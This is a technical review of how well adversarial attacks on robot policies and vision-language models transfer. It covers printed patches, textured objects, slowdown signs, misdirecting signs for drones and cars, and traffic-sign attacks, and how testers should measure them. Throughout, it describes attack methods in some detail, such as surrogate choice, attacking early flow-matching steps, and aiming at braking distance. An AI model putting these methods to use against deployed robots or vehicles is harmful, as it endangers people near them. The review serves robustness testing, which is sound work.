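| The same study, repaired engine | 5 models | 0.97 (ranks) |
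| The same study, RoboDojo | 8 models | 0.81 (ranks) |
| *BWM*, learned video simulator | 6 tasks, one policy | 0.91 |

Most of these samples are very small. With six tasks, the usual 95% interval for BWM's correlation runs from about 0.37 to 0.99. A high correlation also doesn't mean the rates match, and BWM's predictions were off by 14.7 points on average.

The rise in correlation from 0.40 to 0.97 is also fragile. It depends partly on HyVLA, which succeeded in 94 of 100 episodes in the repaired engine, just behind another policy with 95. HyVLA succeeded in 196 of 200 further episodes, and using its combined rate of 96.7% would lower the correlation to 0.87. The top four policies had similar real-robot scores, at 20 to 24 successes out of 30. The researchers retrained every policy for the real tasks, so the simulated and real tests used different checkpoints.

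Agreement with another simulator is weak evidence that a simulator matches reality. Ctrl-World, a learned simulator, had a correlation of 0.986 with the simulator RoboTwin over five policies, but only 0.19 with a real robot over six tasks. The first test compared policies and the second compared tasks, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the high correlation with RoboTwin didn't indicate how poorly Ctrl-World would match the real robot.

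### Why the correlation may not hold under attack

Much of the correlation between simulator and real-robot results on ordinary tasks comes from differences in difficulty that appear in both. In the π0 experiment, the hardest starting position was hard in both, and the correlation disappeared when Badithela and colleagues left that position out. An attack test usually compares attacks on the same tasks, so differences in task difficulty don't raise the correlation.

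Attacks also push robots into unfamiliar situations. The first version of BWM was trained only on successful episodes. It predicted an average success rate of 87% for a policy that really achieved 51%, and it showed the robot folding a towel correctly every time, although the real rate was 64%. Adding failed episodes to the training data reduced the average prediction to 59%. But those failures were ordinary, and an attacked robot may fail in ways missing from the simulator's training data. A learned simulator of this kind could therefore hide an attack's effect.

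The search makes the problem worse. Suppose 10 of 1,000 possible changes would make both the simulated and the real robot fail, and the simulator wrongly shows a failure for 2% of the other 990, or about 20. The simulator is right about 98% of the changes, but a search that collects every simulated failure will return about 30 changes, and only 10 of them will make the real robot fail.

### Combining many simulated trials with a few real ones

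A tester can measure the simulator's error on some real attacked episodes and use that error to correct the result of a much larger simulated test. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference, and Badithela and colleagues apply it to robots in a method called SureSim.

The tester runs $n$ episodes both on the real robot and in the simulator, and another $N$ in the simulator only. Let $Y_i$ be 1 if the real robot fails in paired episode $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. Let $f_i$ be the simulated result for the same episode and $f_j$ the result of each extra simulation. The estimated real failure rate is

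$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i)$$

The first term is the failure rate in the extra simulations, and the second corrects it by the average difference between the real and simulated results.

Suppose an attack causes failures in 580 of 1,000 extra simulations. In 40 paired episodes, the simulated and real robots both fail in 17, only the simulated robot fails in 5, only the real robot fails in 1, and neither fails in 17. The simulated robot therefore fails in 22 episodes and the real robot in 18, an excess of 10 percentage points in simulation. The corrected estimate of the real robot's failure rate is 58% − 10% = 48%.

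The approximate 95% interval is

$$\hat\mu \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{s_f^2}{N} + \frac{s_d^2}{n}}$$

where $s_f^2$ is the variance of the simulated results (0.58 × 0.42 = 0.244) and $s_d^2$ is the variance of the paired differences. Six of the 40 pairs differ, so $s_d^2$ is 6/40 − 0.10² = 0.14. The interval is 48% ± 12 points. The 40 real episodes alone would give 45% ± 15, and it would take about 66 of them to match the combined interval.

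The simulations help only if the paired results agree often enough. If the simulated and real outcomes had the same failure rates but were unrelated, the interval would widen to ±22 points, which is wider than it would be without the simulator. More simulations can't fix this, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 40 pairs.

SureSim uses an interval that remains valid with small samples. With 60 paired trials, it reduced the number of real trials needed by over 25% for the diffusion policy and by over 20% for π0 from four starting positions. It gave no reduction in the case where the correlation was −0.05.

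The method requires the tester to choose the paired episodes at random from the same range of conditions as the simulated ones. Badithela and colleagues met this requirement only approximately, because their real objects were mostly toy kitchen items and the extra simulated objects came from a separate library. In an attack test, trying only the most successful simulated attacks on the real robot would bias the correction. The tester should instead fix one attack, or one rule for generating attacks, and then draw the real episodes at random.

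A correction measured on clean episodes can't be used for attacked ones, because the simulator may be accurate for normal movements but wrong about the failures an attack causes. To estimate how much the attack adds to the failure rate, the tester also needs paired clean episodes and should subtract the corrected clean rate from the corrected attacked rate.

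## Whether an attack found on one policy works on others

An attacker who can't experiment on the target robot can build the attack on a surrogate, a model they own, then use it on the target. If the attack still works, it has transferred. The attacker makes all the failed attempts in private and may not need to query the target at all. Testers care about transfer because it determines whether a weakness in one policy is a reason to worry about others. SABER's instruction attacks, trained on π0.5, also lowered the success rates of five other policies. Results for image attacks range from near-total failure of the target to no clear effect.

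### Why an attack might transfer

Many developers build policies on the same public image encoders. If two policies use the same encoder unchanged, a patch that distorts the features in one distorts them identically in the other. Further training makes the encoders less alike. Policies can also share training data, and those that learned from the same demonstrations may depend on the same visual cues, such as where the gripper appears in the wrist camera's image. Attacks that aim at particular outputs transfer more easily between policies with the same action format. For example, an attack that pushes OpenVLA towards a certain action bin has no equivalent in a policy that doesn't divide actions into bins.

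Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, make the encoder argument precise. They assume that the target's image features are roughly a linear function of the surrogate's. Let $\Delta z$ be the change that a patch causes in the surrogate's features and $\Delta g$ the change in the target's. Then

$$\|\Delta g\| \ge \sigma_{\min}\|\Delta z\| - \varepsilon$$

where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest factor by which the linear function scales any change, and $\varepsilon$ limits the part of the change that the function misses. A patch that shifts the surrogate's features far enough must therefore shift the target's too. When the researchers fitted such a function, it explained about 65% of the variation in the target's features.

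The bound can easily guarantee nothing, though, because $\sigma_{\min}$ is zero if the function removes even one direction of change. A shift in features also doesn't necessarily make the task fail.

### Designing a transfer test

The tester should finish designing the attack before running it on any target policy, then leave it unchanged. If the tester changes the attack after running it on a target, the rollouts on that target are part of the search and should be included in the query count.

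Every target needs its own clean score and control condition, since a random patch can harm one policy and not another. The surrogate needs both too, because if the attack doesn't work on the surrogate, its failure on the target shows nothing about transfer.

To find out why an attack transfers, the tester needs policies that differ in one respect at a time. π0 and π0-FAST are useful for this because, according to *RobustVLA* (2025), they share a pretrained vision-language model and have similar architectures, but generate actions differently. π0 refines a continuous action from noise, while π0-FAST predicts action tokens one after another. If a patch built on π0 failed on π0-FAST, this difference would be the most likely cause. OpenVLA and π0 differ in so many ways that it would be hard to tell why a patch failed to transfer between them.

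### A patch built on OpenVLA

Lu and colleagues' attack, UPA-RFAS, produces a single patch covering 5% of the image. Training alternates between adding an invisible change to each image to weaken the patch and adjusting the patch to work despite that change. This should discourage patterns that exploit quirks of the surrogate model. Two further loss terms draw the model's attention to the patch and make the patch's features conflict with the instruction.

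These refinements added little to the attack. In one transfer test, removing any one of them raised the target policy's success rate by at most 2 percentage points, while removing the part that shifts the image features raised it from 61.5% to 85.75%.

The patch reduced the average success rate of the surrogate, an OpenVLA model that its developers had fine-tuned on LIBERO's Long suite, from 76.5% to 0.5%, while a random patch reduced it only to 71.7%. The table shows the results for other policies, with each figure based on 400 episodes. The earlier patches are versions of Wang and colleagues' attacks, built on the same surrogate.

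| Target | Clean | Best earlier patch | UPA-RFAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all suites | 98.25% | 41.25% | 5.75% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model per suite | 97% | 60.75% | 43.5% |
| π0 | 92% | 88.5% | 86% |

OpenVLA-OFT is a retrained OpenVLA, so the large drops show transfer to a close relative. π0 is a much better test of transfer to an unrelated policy, and the effect on it is small. The 2.5-point advantage over the best earlier patch amounts to ten episodes out of 400. The table for π0 has no results for a random patch, so the 6-point drop may come from having any patch in view.

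π0's image encoder and one of OpenVLA's two encoders started from the same public model, SigLIP, so a common origin is evidently not enough for strong transfer. The two policies' later training was very different. *Benchmarking the Generality of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes π0's training data as about 10,000 hours of manipulation on seven robot configurations. OpenVLA learned from a separate collection of more than 900,000 demonstrations.

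The two OpenVLA-OFT rows differ almost only in fine-tuning data. Like the surrogate, the joint model had learned the Long tasks, but the specialists for the other three suites hadn't. On those three suites, the joint model completed 5.7% of tasks under attack and the specialists 57%, which suggests that shared training data helps a patch transfer. However, when Lu and colleagues built the patch on a surrogate trained on real-robot recordings instead of LIBERO, the joint model still completed fewer tasks than the specialists, 44% compared with 73%. The joint model is probably more fragile in general, and shared data may explain only part of the difference.

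### One patch on five policies

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, tested a wider range of targets. They used FastWAM as the surrogate. It is a world action model, the type of image-predicting policy that BadWAM attacks. The patch is a 25 cm square laid flat beneath the first movable object named in the instruction, so it doesn't cover the object.

The software adjusts the patch's colours over 8,000 steps to maximise the change in FastWAM's internal state just before the model produces an action. One version measures the size of that change (RMS) and the other measures the change in direction (cosine). All the training images came from the Long suite. The researchers also rebuilt four earlier attacks, including UPA-RFAS, on FastWAM with the same data, patch size and placement. Each success rate below is an average over 400 episodes.

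| Policy | Clean | Random patch | Best earlier attack | RMS version | Cosine version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM (surrogate) | 95.50% | 62.25% | 36.00% | 35.25% | 32.50% |
| LaWAM | 99.00% | 92.25% | 56.00% | 41.75% | 36.75% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.50% | 86.00% | 45.00% | 41.25% | 38.75% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.25% | 87.50% | 55.25% | 49.25% | 50.00% |
| π0 | 93.00% | 76.25% | 34.75% | 24.25% | 26.00% |

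The random patch lowered FastWAM's success rate by 33 points and LaWAM's by only 7, so a control measured on one policy would be badly wrong for the other. Since the random patch had so little effect on LaWAM, the policy's fall from 99% to 41.75% and 36.75% with the two optimised patches is mostly due to their pattern. Their position also matters, because LaWAM completed between 80% and 91% of tasks when the same patches were elsewhere on the table.

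Results on some of the held-out tasks were weaker than the averages. On the Spatial suite, Cosmos Policy completed 89% of tasks with the random patch, 82% with the RMS version and 74% with the cosine version.

Oddly, the patches harmed π0 more than the surrogate, FastWAM, so their effect can't depend only on peculiarities of FastWAM. Any striking picture beneath the object might have the same effect. A control with an ordinary image, like the barcodes in the Eva-VLA tests, would check this.

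The results also show that the same attack method can transfer better in one test than in another. Under UPA-RFAS, π0's success rate was 86% in the original test and 49% when Liu and colleagues rebuilt the attack with FastWAM as the surrogate. They also changed the patch's placement, as the original test had kept patches away from the objects. In the new position, even a random patch reduced π0's success rate to 76%.

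### How independent the targets are

The four targets have too much in common to count as four separate confirmations. LaWAM and Cosmos Policy are world action models, like the surrogate. All four policies score above 90% on LIBERO, so they almost certainly learned from its demonstrations, which share the same arm, cameras and objects. An attack that exploits something in those demonstrations could work on every policy in the table and still fail on a policy trained for another robot.

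The effect was largest on π0, so being the same type of model didn't predict its size here. Even if the four targets were independent draws from all robot policies, and we counted the attack as successful on all four, the Wilson lower limit on its success rate across policies would be only 51%. As with tasks, the sample size for a general claim is the number of policies tested, not the number of episodes.

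### When policies encode actions differently

In AttackVLA, Li and colleagues applied each attack method to OpenVLA, SpatialVLA and π0-FAST. The results therefore show how widely each method works, but not whether a patch made for one policy works on another.

Two of the methods, UADA and UPA, could not run on π0-FAST. Both assume that each action token stands for one bin in a number's range, which lets the attacker calculate which token is furthest from the correct one. π0-FAST's tokens describe the shape of a whole movement, so no single token corresponds to a position. The missing results are not evidence that π0-FAST is robust.

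The reported success rates for TMA, an attack that pushes the policy towards an action the attacker chooses, were 100% on OpenVLA, 55% on SpatialVLA and 25% on π0-FAST. These rates count all failed tasks, including any the policy would have failed without an attack. Retrained copies of π0-FAST failed 22% to 25% of tasks with no attack, so TMA may have had no effect on π0-FAST.

Attacks that freeze the arm avoid most of this problem, because a working policy rarely stays still for a whole episode. FreezeVLA, an image attack, froze OpenVLA in 95% of trials, SpatialVLA in 73% and π0-FAST in 60%. RoboGCG, which adds text to the instruction, froze the same policies in 79%, 7% and 0% of trials. A tester can compare policies with different action formats by aiming the attack at something they all have, such as image features or the final movement command, and scoring every policy by what the robot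 does.

### A sign that slows the model down

*Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (Han, Wu and Chen, 2026) tests whether an attack transfers between general vision-language models that make driving decisions in text. The attack places a readable sign in the camera's view. The sign gives the model several conflicting reasoning tasks, so the model writes a much longer answer and decides later.

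They built the signs on Gemma3-27B with an evolutionary search that recombined parts of sentences. Running every candidate in full would have been slow, so the software scored the first 32 tokens of each answer for words that tend to begin long answers, and ran only a few candidates per round to the end. They then tested four signs, without changing them further, on 3,000 new road images, three times each. The table shows how many times longer the models took with a sign than without one.

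| Model | Range over four signs |
|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 2.25 to 6.96 |
| Qwen3-VL | 1.81 to 3.11 |
| Kimi-VL | 1.15 to 2.24 |

Signs built using Gemma3 also slowed Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL, which come from other developers, and this is the evidence that the attack transfers between models. The headline figure of 6.96 comes from testing Gemma3 itself on new images, so it doesn't show transfer between models. Help Net Security's *An AI overthinking attack can tie a robot up* mistakenly calls Gemma3 closely related to the model used to build the signs. The sign that slowed Gemma3 most was comparatively weak on Kimi-VL, so an attacker can't reliably pick the best sign in advance.

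Gemma3 may have slowed most for reasons other than the signs being built on it. On a set of 100 images, a generic request to reason step by step, not optimised for any model, made Gemma3 take 3.5 times as long, and Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL about 1.3 times as long. Gemma3 therefore seems easier to slow down in general. The other two are "thinking" versions that probably reason at some length even without a sign, so the same added delay gives a smaller ratio. Reporting the added seconds alongside the ratios would help.

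Random text had almost no effect on any of the three models. Han and colleagues also took prompts from earlier attacks on text-only models and printed them on the images. These did almost nothing to Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL, although one set slowed Gemma3 by a factor of 2.4 to 3.8. The new signs did slow Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL, so the old prompts failed because they didn't suit the new setting, not because the two models resist slowdown attacks.

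### Why flow-matching policies looked robust

Flow-matching policies such as π0 and π0.5 start each action chunk as random numbers and refine it in $K$ steps. At step $k$, the network takes the current draft $A_k$ and the observation $o$, and outputs a velocity $v$, the direction in which the draft should move:

$$A_{k+1} = A_k + \frac{1}{K}\,v(A_k, o)$$

Several studies found the π0 family harder to disturb than OpenVLA, but explained this differently. *RobustVLA* credits the way π0 generates actions, because π0 did better than π0-FAST at nearly every noise level. Li and colleagues point to the action format, since π0-FAST was the most robust of their three policies. Fei and colleagues point to varied training data, which would explain why both π0 and π0-FAST do well. The attacks may also have worked less well on the π0 family because researchers had developed most of them on OpenVLA.

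In *DRIFT*, Tae and Lee (2026) argue that an attack found on one policy is a poor fit for others. Their patch covers about 2% of the wrist camera's image, over the gripper. Using white-box access, they optimise it to change the velocity the policy predicts at the first refinement step as much as possible. Later steps start from the altered draft, so the error carries forward. When they showed π0 the patch only at an early step and the clean image at the remaining steps, the deviation shrank at first and then roughly tripled.

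The table shows the share of each policy's normal successes that were lost under attack, averaged over the four LIBERO suites. The patches for π0.5 and the EDPA patch for π0 were 64 pixels wide instead of 32.

| Attack | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random patch | 3.7% | 6.5% |
| UADA | 13.2% | 30.5% |
| EDPA | 25.3% | 1.5% |
| DRIFT | 99.8% | 99.3% |

The earlier attacks' poor results are therefore not evidence that these policies are robust. One of those results was also partly bad luck. On the Spatial suite, UADA averaged 34.7% against π0.5 over three random seeds, with a standard deviation of 46.2 points. A spread that wide means one seed produced a patch that made most or all of the tasks fail, while the other two seeds' patches made very few fail, and an attacker would keep the patch that worked.

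DRIFT transferred poorly between π0 and π0.5. A patch built on π0 removed 8.9% of π0.5's successes, barely more than a random patch did, and a patch built on π0.5 removed 24.7% of π0's. Tae and Lee's conclusion that an effective attack needs gradient access to the deployed policy is too strong. Liu and colleagues rebuilt the DRIFT patch on FastWAM, and it reduced π0's success rate to 34.75%, compared with 76.25% for a random patch. The conclusion may still hold for small patches in the wrist camera's view.

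### A weak attack or a robust policy

Tests of the trajectory-coupled attack on π0.5 show that a weak attack can make a policy look robust. Pan and colleagues ran four white-box or random methods on one LIBERO task, changing each pixel by at most 3/255 of the brightness range. Random noise and an adapted image-classifier attack caused no failures. The other two methods, which took 40 optimisation steps each time the policy ran, lowered the success rate by 98 percentage points. With three steps, the trajectory-coupled attack lowered it by about 7 points, even at looser pixel limits.

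One of the two successful methods used only the final action. Ignoring the refinement steps therefore can't be the whole reason earlier attacks failed, at least when the attacker can alter the entire image. Attacking those steps helped more when the limit on image changes was tight. At a limit of 1/255, the trajectory-coupled attack lowered the success rate by 38 points, while the final-action attack lowered it by 17.

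The two studies differ on how many steps to attack. Pan and colleagues attacked all of them, while Tae and Lee found that attacking the first three or five steps worked less well than attacking only the first. In their measurements, the changes that most disturbed the first step partly opposed those that most disturbed the last, so combining them weakened the patch. The results may differ because Pan and colleagues computed a new change for each image, while DRIFT needs a single patch that works on every image.

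In an adaptive test, the tester redesigns a failed attack around the way the policy produces its actions, and must also show that the new attack was functioning as intended. Pan and colleagues checked that the gradient was non-zero in every run. A black-box tester can check that changing the image changes the loss by more than the loss varies between repeated calls with the same image. This takes extra queries on a flow-matching policy, which starts from new random numbers on each call and can give different actions for the same image. Averaging several calls reduces this variation, and fixing the starting numbers removes it if the interface allows that.

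The tester should also try several random starts and more than one perturbation limit. Tae and Lee limited how far each pixel of the patch could move from its starting colour, on a scale from 0 to 1. DRIFT removed at most 8.2% of successes at a limit of 0.05, and 97% at 0.1. Testing only at 0.05 would not have shown how close the policy was to failing.

In a transfer test, the tester can also change the surrogate. A patch built on OpenVLA almost disabled its relative OpenVLA-OFT but hardly affected π0, so the target's closest public relative is the obvious first surrogate. It shouldn't be the only one, because DRIFT patches barely carried over from π0 to its close relative π0.5, while patches built on the unrelated FastWAM made π0 fail about three-quarters of its tasks.

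## When simulated attacks work on physical robots

An attack that transfers between simulated policies can still fail on a physical robot. A printed patch looks different from the image file it came from, and the robot doesn't move exactly as it does in simulation. Only a few studies of robot arms have tested attacks on hardware, and most leave out the trial counts or controls needed to interpret the results.

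### What changes on a robot

| Change | What it does | Attacks it threatens most |
|---|---|---|
| Printing and colour | Printers shift colours and blur fine detail | Patches and textures that depend on exact pixels |
| Light | Shadows and glare change an object's colours during a task | Patches, textures and lighting attacks |
| Viewpoint | The object looks smaller, tilted or partly hidden | Patches tuned to one camera position |
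| Camera processing | Automatic exposure, sharpening and compression alter the image | Faint patterns |
| Control delay | The robot acts on an image that is already old | Attacks that compute a new change for every image |
| Safety limits | The controller caps speed and force or stops the arm | Attacks that aim for large or violent movements |
| Operators | Someone removes a strange object or presses the stop button | Conspicuous objects and searches with many attempts |

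An attack that alters the image inside the robot's computer avoids the problems caused by printing, lighting and viewpoint. Attacks that change the instruction avoid all camera problems because the text reaches the policy unchanged, but an operator might still read the instruction and reject it.

Attackers can prepare for a change of viewpoint by tuning the attack on several images. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) designed signs with readable text to misdirect drones and cars controlled by general-purpose vision-language models. In a simulated emergency landing, signs tuned to a single image misdirected GPT-4o in 84% of the images they were tuned on but only 48% of new ones. Signs tuned on several images at once succeeded in 73% of the original images and 71% of new ones.

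Compression seems to matter less, at least for large patches. Even after strong JPEG compression, the patches in *Hidden in Plain Sight* made OpenVLA fail 90% of simulated tasks.

Safety limits make scoring harder. If an attack makes the arm lunge and the controller stops it, the task fails but nobody gets hurt. A tester who records only task failures will count this as a successful attack, even though the safety system worked. The log should therefore show each time a limit was triggered or an operator intervened.

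### The textured sphere

In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed hardware results for a black-box attack on VLAs. They wrapped a 128-by-128-pixel texture around a ball 6 cm across and placed it at random in the workspace of a two-armed robot. They targeted π0 and RDT, a policy that generates movements by gradually removing noise. The search covered 13 RoboTwin tasks.

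In each iteration, the software ran the task once without the ball and twice with it, using a slightly different texture each time. It then used SPSA to update the texture. The loss combined task failure, distance from the clean path, sudden changes of direction and the smoothness of the texture.

The search ran 500 iterations for each of the 26 combinations of policy and task, with up to three rollouts per iteration, for a maximum of 39,000 rollouts. At a minute each, these would take a physical robot 27 days of continuous work. The actual number was probably lower, about 30,000 at the success rates reported for uncluttered tables, because the software skipped the two attacked rollouts whenever the clean one failed. Such a search is practical only in a simulator, where it took about a week on one GPU.

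The search software minimises the loss, but in the printed formulas, the terms for task failure and path deviation increase when the attack works. This is probably a mistake in the write-up, but anyone who used those formulas to reproduce the search would be looking for a harmless texture.

The other detail is the size of the trial changes to the texture, which start at 1% of the colour range and shrink by 5% at a time. Yang and colleagues don't say how often the changes shrink. If they shrink at every iteration, the two textures differ by less than one brightness level of an ordinary image after 32 of the 500 iterations. Any difference between the two rollouts would then be mostly due to chance.

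In simulation, the ball lowered the average success rate on uncluttered tables by 32 points for RDT and 40 for π0. RoboTwin also has a Hard mode with random lighting, different surfaces and irrelevant objects. Without the ball, these ordinary changes lowered average success by 24 points for RDT and 40 for π0, so they harmed π0 as much as the attack did.

The study did not test a plain ball as a control, but one comparison suggests that the texture mattered in simulation. When the researchers optimised the texture only to cause sudden changes of direction, the ball lowered success by 8 points for RDT and 12 for π0, less than in the full attack. If the texture made no difference, the drops would have been about the same. The researchers report no similar comparison on the physical robot.

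### Two ways to measure hardware transfer

For the hardware test, Yang and colleagues 3D-printed the ball and tried it on five of the 13 tasks. All five had been part of the search, so the test doesn't show whether the ball would work on a new task. They report a transfer rate, which is the drop in success on the robot divided by the drop in simulation:

$$T = \frac{c_{\text{robot}} - a_{\text{robot}}}{c_{\text{sim}} - a_{\text{sim}}}$$

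Here $c$ is the clean success rate and $a$ is the rate with the ball present. For RDT on a task called Grab Roller, the drops were 32 and 39 points, so the transfer rate was 82%. Over the five tasks, the transfer rate averaged 81.4% for RDT and 82.2% for π0. The paper's text gives these figures as drops in success rate ("dropped by 81.4% and 82.2%"), but the average drops on the robot were 26 points for RDT and 32 points for π0.

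The choice of measure affects the conclusion, because both policies were less successful on the robot even without the ball and so had fewer successes to lose:

| | Success in simulation | Success on the robot | Drop, simulation / robot | Share of successes lost, simulation / robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDT, Grab Roller | 72% → 33% | 55% → 23% | 39 / 32 points | 54% / 58% |
| RDT, all five tasks | 58% → 27% | 43% → 18% | 31 / 26 points | 54% / 59% |
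| π0, all five tasks | 76% → 37% | 60% → 28% | 39 / 32 points | 51% / 53% |

The ball reduced success by fewer percentage points on the physical robot than in simulation. As a share of the clean success rate, however, the drop was larger on the robot for every combination of policy and task. The share is the better measure of whether the attack still worked after printing, because clean success rates differ between simulation and the robot.

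Both measures combine the effect of the texture with the effect of having a ball on the table. To isolate the texture's effect, the tester can replace the clean success rate $c$ in the formula with the success rate when a plain ball is on the table, both in simulation and on the robot.

The paper doesn't give the number of hardware trials. If every success rate came from the same number of trials, that number must be above 50, because the results include both 35% and 36%. The 20 success rates would then require over 1,000 trials in total, which is a lot for a hardware test.

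The ten transfer rates are also closer together than chance should allow, all between 79% and 84%. If each success rate came from 100 trials, random variation on the robot alone would give each transfer rate a standard error of 13 to 26 points. The paper doesn't explain the close agreement. The size of the effect on the robot remains doubtful because the trial counts are missing, and its cause is also doubtful because there was no comparison with a plain ball.

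### Printed patches and signs

Three other attacks have some hardware evidence. Wang and colleagues printed a white-box patch and placed it in view of an industrial arm. *Hidden in Plain Sight* presents DURA, a black-box attack that makes patches that look like ordinary pictures. Burbano and colleagues printed their signs and photographed them from a small robotic car.

| Attack | Result in simulation | Result on hardware | Hardware trials | Compared with |
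|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textured sphere | Success down 32 to 40 points | Success down 26 to 32 points | Not given | No ball |
| Wang and colleagues' patch | Up to 100% failure | Just over 43% failure | 100 | No patch |
| DURA (black-box) | 79% to 86% failure | Arm froze when the patch was in view | Not given | Patch removed |
| CHAI's signs (GPT-4o) | Drone landed on the wrong roof in 92% of runs | Wrong answer for 88% to 93% of photographs | Not given | No sign |

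The fall from 100% in simulation to 43% on the robot for Wang and colleagues' patch does not reliably measure how much an attack loses on hardware, because the two tests differ in the arm, the tasks and the definition of success. In simulation, they pasted the patch into the image at a fixed position and angle, and counted every failed task. On the robot, they used only tasks that the policy completed without the patch. The main paper describes three kinds of task, while the supplement lists four tasks, three of which involve putting a toy vegetable on a plate or in a bowl.

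If the 100 trials were independent, the 95% interval for the robot's failure rate would run from about 34% to 53%. The failure rate on new tasks is much more uncertain because so few tasks were tested. The researchers tested a random-noise patch in simulation but report no such test on the robot, so some of the 43% may come from having any bright patch in view.

DURA starts from an ordinary picture, adds noise to it, and uses an image generator to remove the noise in small steps. At each step, it places many variations of the picture in recorded camera images, runs the policy on those images, and adjusts the picture towards the variations that bring the policy's action closest to the attacker's target. The robot doesn't have to move during the search.

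The reported budget is 204,800 queries per patch. If a query means one candidate picture shown in a batch of 16 camera images, the search would require almost 3.3 million policy calls.

In simulation, an ordinary picture in the same place raised OpenVLA's failure rate from 23.5% to 39.5%, about a quarter of the increase under DURA's black-box attack. DURA's results headed "Physical" come from simulated tasks, as do those in Wang and colleagues' paper.

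The hardware evidence is a demonstration in which a Franka arm had to put a slice of bread in a basket. The arm froze when the patch entered the camera's view, continued when someone removed it, and froze again when it returned. This is good evidence that inserting the patch stopped the arm. But the researchers didn't insert an ordinary picture in the same way, so the patch's specific pattern may not have been the cause. They also report no success rate over repeated trials.

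CHAI's drone results all come from simulation. For the hardware test, Burbano and colleagues parked a second small car in front of the first, so the correct decision was to stop. They put a sign on or beside the parked car, showed the models photographs from the first car's camera, and asked what to do. GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer for 4% of photographs without a sign, 88% with the sign on the car, and 93% with the sign beside it. For InternVL, a smaller open model, the rate rose from 17% without a sign to 54% and 42%, respectively.

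These rates measure wrong answers, not collisions. The photographs varied in lighting and in the positions of the sign and the parked car, so they are a reasonable test of whether the signs remain readable. For the comparison, the researchers removed the whole sign. They would have needed a blank sign or one with unrelated text to show that the wording caused the change.

Text survives printing better than a pixel pattern, probably because people design letters to be readable from different angles. But colour also mattered in the simulated landing task. The best wording misdirected GPT-4o in 25.5% of images in plain black and white, and in 72.75% with optimised colours. A sign that prints in the wrong colours could therefore lose much of its effect.

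### What driving research found

Researchers have tested attacks on cars for longer than attacks on VLAs. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs made in a black-box setting consistently fooled a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving. Researchers later studied whether a missed sign changes what the car does, and whether an attack that fools one car also fools others.

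Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, studied patches that hide stop signs from object detectors. They printed the signs at full size, filmed them from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often each detector missed them at each distance. They then ran a complete driving system in a simulator and deleted its stop-sign detections at the measured rates.

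Across five combinations of attack and detector, the average miss rate ranged from 5% to 71%. But the simulated car never ran a stop sign in ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph. The attacks worked best when the sign was far away, where missing it hardly matters. At 30 mph, the car needs about 15 metres to stop, and one detector still found the attacked sign in 90% of frames when it was 15 to 20 metres away. The car's tracking software also keeps an object in memory after the detector loses it, so the car can stop even if the detector misses some frames.

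The researchers then redesigned the attacks to concentrate on the distances that determine whether the car can stop. They also changed how often the search used each apparent sign size, since earlier attacks had sampled all sizes equally. A sign of width $L$ at distance $D$ appears $s = fL/D$ pixels wide, where $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. For a car moving at constant speed, the number of frames in which the sign is close to size $s$ is proportional to $1/s^2$, so the camera records many images in which the sign looks small and few in which it looks large.

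With both changes, the car ran the stop sign in about 70% of runs on average, although the average miss rate rose by only 17 to 21 percentage points. One of the original attacks also caused violations in half the runs against a different driving system, which braked more gently and used a tracker that drops an object after five missed frames.

An attack on a robot arm probably matters most just before the arm grasps or releases an object, much as an attack on a vehicle matters most within its braking distance. A patch that disturbs most images but not the ones taken then could have little effect on the task. A tester should therefore check that the printed patch is visible at those moments and still changes the policy's actions.

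Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four commercial cars. They rebuilt three published attacks, each with two surrogate models, and tried them on every supported combination of car and sign. That made 30 tests, each run three times.

Only two of the 30 tests succeeded (6.7%), compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the original papers. Both successful tests involved stop signs and the same car, and the attacks worked in all three attempts. One of these attacks had a transfer rate of 18.9% in its original paper, while the attack with the highest rate, 89.8%, failed on every car. Transfer rates between research models therefore predicted poorly which attacks would work on a product.

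Three runs are too few to estimate the success rate of any one combination precisely, since the 95% interval for 0 successes out of 3 extends to 56%. The evidence that these attacks rarely transfer comes from the full set of 30 tests.

The researchers suggest that the cars' memory is part of the explanation. After seeing a sign for as little as one second, three of the four cars stored it until they had driven past, even when it had been out of sight for a minute. To hide a sign from such a car, the attack must work every time the car might detect it. If the car has ten chances to detect the sign and the attack has an independent 90% chance of working each time, it hides the sign for the whole approach only 35% of the time ($0.9^{10}$). Making a false sign appear is easier because the attack only has to work once. With an independent 10% chance at each of ten moments, it would work 65% of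 the time ($1 - 0.9^{10}$).

However, memory can't explain the whole pattern, because the only car that didn't store signs resisted every attack, and the car that two attacks fooled did store them.

Robot tests could also follow the example of the driving tests. Wang, Xie and colleagues measured the light, drove at a fixed 5 mph and confirmed that each car recognised the unaltered signs in all three runs. The low speed was necessary for safety, but it gave the cars more images of each sign than they would get at normal road speeds, which may have made hiding a sign harder.

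### Predicting failures before a hardware test

Testers can save time on physical robots by predicting which conditions are most likely to make a policy fail. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboART, a tool for making these predictions. RoboART uses an image generator to edit ordinary camera images, for example by changing the lighting or adding distracting objects. It then runs an anomaly detector made for that policy on the edited images and uses the output to predict the policy's success rate.

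The researchers checked the predictions in more than 500 hardware trials under twelve altered conditions. Predicted and real success rates differed by less than 19 percentage points on average. Part of the difference is chance, because about 42 trials per condition gives a standard error of up to 8 percentage points.

An average error of nearly 19 points is acceptable for choosing which conditions to test first. Collecting extra training data in the conditions that RoboART predicted would be worst made the policies two to seven times as successful. But the error is too large for predictions to replace a hardware test of an attack like the textured ball, whose reported effect was 26 to 32 points.

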